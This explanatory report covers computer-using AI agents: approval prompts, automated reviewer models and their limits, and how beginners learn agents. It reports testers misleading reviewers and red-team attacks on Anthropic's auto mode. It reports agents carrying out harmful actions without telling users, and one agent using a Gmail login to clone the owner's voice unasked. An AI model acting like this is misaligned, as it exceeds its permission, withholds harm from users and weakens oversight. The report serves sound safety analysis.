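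The command a user is asked to approve may not show what it will do. `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the relevant fact may also lie in an earlier step. For example, an agent might copy a salary list into a project folder and later ask to share that folder with a client, which looks harmless if the user has forgotten that the list was copied there.

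An agent may receive a fact the user doesn't have and still not tell the user. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents on tasks in which a page showed that the requested action would hurt someone. In one set of tests, agents running on DeepSeek models always received that page before deciding, yet 39% to 87% of runs ended with the harmful action. Agents that went ahead almost never told the user about the harm.

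When a model batches actions, the user may be asked to approve a step too early. Suppose the model requests three actions in one response: click "Continue to payment", click the point where "Place order" should appear, and take a screenshot. If the harness asks for approval only once, before the batch, the user sees the page as it was before the first click, and nobody has yet seen the final total. The harness should therefore check each action just before running it, and take a new screenshot before asking about the order. If the user refuses, the harness can treat the refusal like a failed action and skip the rest of the batch.

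### A second model as reviewer

Automatic review has another model decide whether to allow an action. In Codex, the sandbox allows routine actions. When the agent asks to do something outside it, a separate agent considers the user's request, the security policy and the likely effects, then approves or denies the action. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* for keeping acting and reviewing separate, because an agent trained to finish the task is under pressure to treat approval as an obstacle.

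In an example of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, the sandbox allowed 9,280. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. Manual approval would have meant 720 interruptions.

In tests with artificial cases, the reviewer denied 90.3% of overeager actions, such as deleting data or weakening security settings without being asked. Anthropic's equivalent, auto mode, blocked 937 (89%) of the dangerous commands from the experiment with paid testers, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers caught only six that auto mode had let through, so having a person approve every command as well would have added very little. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands auto mode would have blocked in the same experiment, which also matters to someone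 trying to get work done.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, using a model to grade them. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the difference may partly reflect the kind of work people did in each.

Automatic review also lowered the rates of unsafe outcomes on OpenAI's computer-use safety benchmark, described earlier:

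| Model | Without automatic review | With automatic review |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.0% | 4.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% | 1.8% |

Review removed about four fifths of Sol's unsafe outcomes but only a quarter of Astra's. Astra's remaining unsafe outcomes may be harder to recognise, or the smaller effect may be chance, since a change of 0.6 percentage points would be about one task in 200. Astra without review did better than Sol with it, so the choice of model mattered more than the reviewer on this test.

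A reviewer also needs enough information, and the developers disagree about how much. Chrome's reviewer receives only a short description of the proposed action and none of the page's text, so text on a malicious page can't reach it directly. Anthropic gave its reviewer more context, such as whether a code repository is public, after Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked auto mode with artificial cases. The share of attacks that auto mode missed fell from 12% to 7%. More context helps the reviewer recognise a bad action, but it can also give an attacker more ways to influence the decision.

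OpenAI's *Auto-review* warns that Codex's reviewer evaluates only the agent's requests to cross a boundary, so an agent can overwrite a good file inside the project folder without triggering a review. Testers have also misled the reviewer into approving commands it should have denied. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

Despite these limits, automatic review is becoming normal. Anthropic made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans in August, and in October announced the same change for most Claude apps. If auto mode blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. But the reviewer is meant to catch dangerous actions, and ordering the wrong cartridge for $34 isn't dangerous. The user still has to catch that kind of mistake, because only they know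 which printer is on the desk.

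## How are non-specialists taught to understand and build these agents?

To catch an agent's mistakes, a user needs some idea of how it works. People reason about computers with mental models, which are simplified and sometimes inaccurate pictures of a system. *From Use to Oversight* (2026), a study of AI writing assistants, distinguishes functional models of how to use a system from structural models of how it works. Someone with a functional model of an agent knows that it can tidy a folder on request. Someone with a structural model also knows that the agent works from still images and that a separate program carries out its clicks. Courses for people who can program teach much of this structure, while guides for everyone else mostly teach use, with some good exceptions.

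### Courses for people who can program

Microsoft and Hugging Face both run beginners' courses that were still online in the summer of 2026. Learners can start Microsoft's *AI Agents for Beginners* with any lesson, and by June it was available in more than 50 translations. Microsoft's *10 Lessons teaching everything you need to know* lists the original lessons, most of which cover ways to structure an agent, such as tool use, planning and teams of agents. KDnuggets' *12 Essential Lessons for Building AI Agents* describes a longer version of the course.

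Hugging Face's *Introduction to Agents* begins by defining an agent as a system with a language model as its "brain" and tools for acting on its surroundings. Learners study a cycle of thinking, acting and observing, then build a small agent called Alfred with the company's programming library. The table compares these courses with Anthropic's calendar tutorial, described earlier, and with a guide for people who don't program.

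| Course or guide | What learners need first | First practical work | Failure and safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | a separate 21-lesson course, if they are new to generative AI | code samples | one of the original ten lessons is about trustworthy agents |
| Hugging Face | basic Python and some knowledge of language models | a simple agent, published online | evaluation is in a bonus unit |
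| Anthropic's calendar tutorial | programming | scheduling a meeting without a conflict | a worked example of an error |
| AI blew my mind | no programming | giving Claude a task in its desktop app | readers may watch or leave |

Hugging Face's *Agents Course documentation* lists monitoring and evaluation outside the main syllabus, so a learner can finish the main units without studying how to measure an agent's success rate. Lesson titles are only a rough guide to content, though, since a lesson on tool use can also cover errors.

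The final assignment is to build an agent for a benchmark and "prove your understanding of Agents on the student leaderboard". But the leaderboard scores only the agent, and in the harness experiments described earlier, the choice of model affected success more than the program around it did. A student could probably climb the leaderboard by switching to a stronger model, without understanding agents any better.

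One learner's account suggests that the practical work teaches how agents are structured. In *Starting the Hugging Face Agents course*, Strick (2025) describes finishing the first unit with a very simple agent and a list of what an engineer can influence: which tools to offer, how to choose and combine them, how to chain the steps together and how to handle failure. All of these belong to the harness. Strick also recognised that engineers cannot change much of the rest without retraining the model.

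### A route without programming

Non-programmers now have their own guides. Ethan Mollick, a business professor, writes a guide to AI products that Willison says was "still all about chat" a year earlier and is now mostly about agents that do hours of work in one go.

The newsletter *AI blew my mind* explains Claude's desktop app in a few steps. The reader opens one of two tabs, gives Claude a task and lets it work. A feature called Dispatch also lets the reader pair a phone with the computer and send tasks from elsewhere, as long as the computer stays on. The newsletter compares this to watching someone control your computer remotely, but tells readers they don't have to watch.

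That teaches someone to use the app in minutes, but leaving for lunch is a poor habit for a beginner, because Claude works on the real desktop without a sandbox and a new user hasn't yet learned which tasks it gets wrong. In August 2026 AI For Humans, another newsletter, advised readers to start with "little stuff", such as a task in Gmail or a clean-up of the downloads folder. Small tasks are a sensible start, but even these carry risks, because an inbox is full of text from strangers and a clean-up can delete the only copy of a file. A beginner could learn as much by letting the agent sort a copy of the folder.

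### Teaching devices and the errors they invite

The shortest common definition of an agent is "a model using tools in a loop". It conveys the most important difference from a chatbot, which is that the model gets the results of its actions and can act again. But it leaves out the harness, the program that runs the tools and can refuse a call. A learner may therefore think the model runs the tools itself and overlook the best place to put a safety check.

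"Loop" can also suggest that the model keeps running between turns, and the "brain" in the Hugging Face course suggests this even more strongly. The model has only the history that the harness resends, which is hardly noticeable within a task but matters a lot across tasks. Suppose a user tells an agent on Monday never to touch a shared folder. In a new session on Tuesday, the model won't have that rule unless the product saved it and includes it in the new history. The user could wrongly expect the model to remember the rule, and could also fail to realize that the browser may still have Monday's logins.

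Teachers can correct this with little effort by printing everything the harness sends on each turn of a short task, such as the calendar example. A learner who has watched the request grow is less likely to think that the model remembers earlier turns.

### The assistant at the keyboard

The comparison between an agent and a person is older than the technology. In a 1984 interview that Willison quotes, Steve Jobs predicted computers that would act as if there were "a little person inside that box". OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) similarly described the model behind Operator as trained to use on-screen buttons, menus and text fields just as people do.

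This comparison explains why an agent can work in a program that nobody adapted for it. It also suggests a good first rule about access, which is that users shouldn't leave an agent alone with anything they wouldn't leave open in front of a stranger. But people watch a screen continuously, while the agent sees only screenshots and can miss a warning that appears and vanishes between two of them. A user who saw the warning may assume that the agent ignored it.

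A human assistant's strengths are also a bad guide to an agent's. The 2025 essay *Computer Use: Modern Moravec's Paradox* contrasts models' gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad with their difficulty using a computer, which seems effortless to people. (Moravec's paradox is the observation that machines often find easy what people find hard, and the reverse.) Models have since become much better at using computers, but the mismatch remains. At normal speed, GPT-6 Astra did much worse than a first-time human player on the real-time games described earlier. An employer who has watched a human assistant write a good report can assume that the assistant can also close a moving pop-up, but the same assumption about an agent may be wrong.

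An agent can also reach places that a person at the keyboard would not, like the browsers that Claude opened on Willison's computer.

### The macro that asks for help

Davies (2026), in *a bad tool always blames the workman*, starts with a tool that office workers already know, the macro. A macro is a recorded series of operations in Word or Excel, such as turning selected data into a chart in the company's colours. Davies, who credits the underlying idea to other writers, then imagines a macro that automates asking for help. It picks a friend from a list of people who are sometimes helpful and emails them to ask for help writing a macro.

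This setup becomes an agent if a language model replaces the friend and the macro runs whatever comes back, then sends the result with the next request. The macro is now a harness, and the model only supplies text. The analogy correctly places the power to act in the harness, which suits Davies' purpose of finding the part of the system that is easiest to regulate. It also makes the danger obvious to anyone in an office, because few people would let a macro run every command that arrived by email.

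The comparison with an ordinary macro is misleading about predictability, because an agent may take different steps on the next run even with the same request. A macro repeats the same operations each time, so a user can test it once and rely on it.

### Building an agent and watching one work

Building a small agent by hand is the surest way to learn about the harness, since the learner has to write it. Building one that uses a screen also shows why clicking is hard. In E2B's *How I taught an AI to use a computer*, the builder first considered using conventional image-recognition models to connect the screen to the language model. These models recognised text and some icons well but couldn't tell a text field from a button, so the builder turned to models that can give exact coordinates on an image.

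Small agents can make the job look too easy. Anthropic's imitation calendar, for example, never loses a connection, and an exercise with no screen hides misplaced clicks and slow pages. If a library supplies the loop, as in the Hugging Face exercise, the learner may finish without writing the most important part. A good second exercise would be to introduce a fault on purpose, such as a calendar that leaves out a meeting, and see whether the agent detects it.

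Clyburn's *Computer use* (2026), a tutorial on Red Hat's site for developers, opens with an agent that takes a photo with a filter and moves some pawns in a chess program. Viewers quickly see that one request can lead to many actions in different programs. But a wrong chess move would have no serious consequences here, so the demonstration is weak evidence for the tutorial's subtitle, "How AI agents can automate almost anything".

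Viewers can also credit the model with work done by other software. In October 2025 Willison tried Browserbase's hosted demonstration of Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model. The model appeared to start by solving a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. Willison wrote that Gemini had solved it, then corrected the post after learning that Browserbase's own software had done so while Gemini was still processing the puzzle. A beginner watching the same screen has little chance of avoiding a mistake that a specialist made.

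Labelling an agent's parts helps non-specialists understand it. Downes (2026), in *Signal Flow*, recommends an interactive page on which the technology journalist Leo Laporte explains a home system of models and agents. Readers choose a request, such as "What's on my calendar?", and click through the stages to see which component does what and how they interact, which a screen recording can't show. They don't need Laporte's equipment, which includes two computers that cost about $10,000 each. But a prepared example shows the system working as intended, so learners also need to work through a failed run, such as the expense claim described earlier.

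### Has computer use been "solved"?

Leon Furze, an author and consultant who advises schools on AI, argues in *Computer Using AI is Solved* (September 2026) that with Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, computer use "has, for the most part, been solved". Furze doesn't consider this artificial general intelligence but thinks educators should pay attention.

Furze had been much less impressed before. *Claude Computer Use* (Furze, 2024) called the first version "highly buggy" and compared it to an early precursor of ChatGPT. *Initial Impressions of OpenAI's Agents* (Furze, 2025) called ChatGPT agent "Unfinished, Unsuccessful, and Unsafe" in its subtitle. The agent's attempt at a PowerPoint presentation went badly, although ChatGPT had been able to make basic ones with code since 2023. Understanding AI, a newsletter that tried three agents in 2025, also disagreed with Furze's later verdict. These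 judgements don't necessarily conflict, because the models changed so much in between. A critic's change of mind is better evidence than steady enthusiasm would be, though Furze didn't repeat a fixed set of tasks each time.

The September article explains what a computer-using agent is and how the products developed, then draws on Furze's own work. Furze regularly uses Claude in Chrome to manage parts of a website, update course materials and handle business administration. Claude Code runs on a separate Mac Mini that holds all of Furze's files, and Furze mostly controls it from a phone. Most of the article's examples come from making the article itself.

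Real work of this kind shows that agents are useful to someone who knows the job and can recognise a bad result. It doesn't show how often they fail, because Furze doesn't count attempts. Furze also checks an earlier prediction that every major browser and operating system would have such an agent within 12 months. Many products appeared, but that doesn't make them reliable. OpenAI released a browser for its agent and later retired it, and Furze hasn't yet met anyone who knows about Microsoft's version.

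"Solved" is a fair description of short tasks like those in the original OSWorld, but not of long ones. Fable 5.1, one of the two models that Furze names, left more than half of the tasks unfinished in Anthropic's modified version of OSWorld 2.0. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, expects scores on that benchmark to climb as they did on its predecessor, where the best score rose from about 30% in July 2025 to about 75% a year later. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has an interest in the forecast, but the rise in scores since June supports it.

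### What one successful run can't show

In October, Furze made a more ambitious demonstration for a symposium of school leaders in Melbourne. *We Can't Understand What We Can't See* (Furze, November 2026) describes how Furze connected Codex on a phone to a home computer, asked GPT-6.1 Sol for "an impressive video" demonstrating its capabilities, and went to bed.

The agent worked for almost three hours. It downloaded elevation data for the Otway Ranges in Australia, built a mapping app, loaded the terrain into the 3D program Blender, designed an eco-tourism retreat and edited a video about it. It also used Furze's Gmail account to sign in to ElevenLabs, a speech service, and narrated the video with Furze's own voice clone. Furze found this out when listening to the narration at breakfast.

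This shows that an agent can carry out a long, open-ended job across several programs without help. It also shows that a finished product reveals little about how an agent made it. Nobody had asked for the voice, mentioned the account, or ruled out using either, and the computer was signed in. A symposium audience could easily admire the result without thinking about the login, which is what a new user most needs to understand.

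Quality is also hard to judge from a demonstration, because most viewers usually lack expertise in the task shown. Furze found the script awful and the buildings horrible but was impressed by the editing, which usually takes Furze about an hour per minute of footage. Furze, who is not a video editor, admits to being easily impressed by it.

Even a flawless run says little about the next one. If an agent succeeds in all of $n$ independent attempts at a task, the success rates $p$ that remain plausible at the usual 95% level are those with

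$$p^n \ge 0.05$$

One successful run rules out only success rates below 5%. Ten in a row rule out rates below 74%, and it takes 59 in a row to rule out rates below 95%. These figures assume that the presenter shows every attempt. An agent that works half the time will produce at least one good run in three attempts 87.5% of the time, so a presenter who shows only the best of three can make it look dependable.

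A teacher can improve this lesson by running the same task ten times and showing all ten results. That might work better than showing more impressive examples. At one school, every teacher had seen plenty of demonstrations, including some by Furze, and had seen AI complete assessments across most of the curriculum, yet some were still designing assessments they believed were "AI-proof". Furze concludes that telling people about the gap between the strongest models and the ones they use doesn't close it. The evidence is a conversation with one school leader, and teachers who have to grade students next week may have other reasons for carrying on as before.

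### How new users understand agents

*Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) studied people who had never used an agent as they tried Operator or Manus, an agent from a Chinese start-up, on deliberately simple tasks. Participants found the agents valuable, perhaps partly because of the novelty, but were unsure how to instruct them, and the agents often didn't behave as participants expected. Manus produced richer results, especially slides, but required more communication and made its intermediate work harder to edit. Operator was more concise but stalled more often while using the computer.

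The participants formed their mental models mostly from what had just happened, because the products gave few clear signs of how they worked. This is a slow and risky way to learn, since a user who believes an agent remembers a rule from last week will find out otherwise only when it breaks the rule. The groups compared had only 9 to 13 people each, and the researchers didn't adjust for the many comparisons they made, so the study is better at identifying difficulties than at showing which product causes more of them.

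*Assistant or Actor?* (2026) gave 20 university students five everyday tasks to complete with OpenClaw, an agent that can browse, send emails and run shell commands. It examined their trust in the agent, their sense of control and their regrets about what they had delegated. The paper treats the user as a kind of programmer who writes a "delegation policy" covering what the agent may do, under what conditions and with how much independence. For the printer cartridge, the policy might tell the agent to use a particular shop, spend at most $40, accept no subscriptions and ask before ordering. Non-programmers can learn to write such a policy, and writing it makes them think about limits before the agent starts. But 20 students who already knew a good deal about AI don't represent the general public.

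Other research has similar gaps. *Exploring Human-AI Collaboration Using Mental Models of Early Adopters* (2025) studies early adopters of multi-agent tools, who are unlikely to be typical users. Work on AI more broadly is plentiful. *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), a research workshop proposal, draws on a review of 88 empirical studies. But the workshop was about how to study mental models of generative AI and agents, so the methods are evidently not settled.

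None of these studies tests whether a course or guide improves people's understanding of agents. A reasonable test would randomly assign beginners to a course or to the same amount of unstructured practice. Both groups would then predict what an agent does when, for example, a warning vanishes or a new session starts, and supervise an agent that makes planted mistakes. The supervision task matters because a learner who answers every question about the loop correctly might still approve a dangerous command out of habit, as most of Anthropic's paid testers did.
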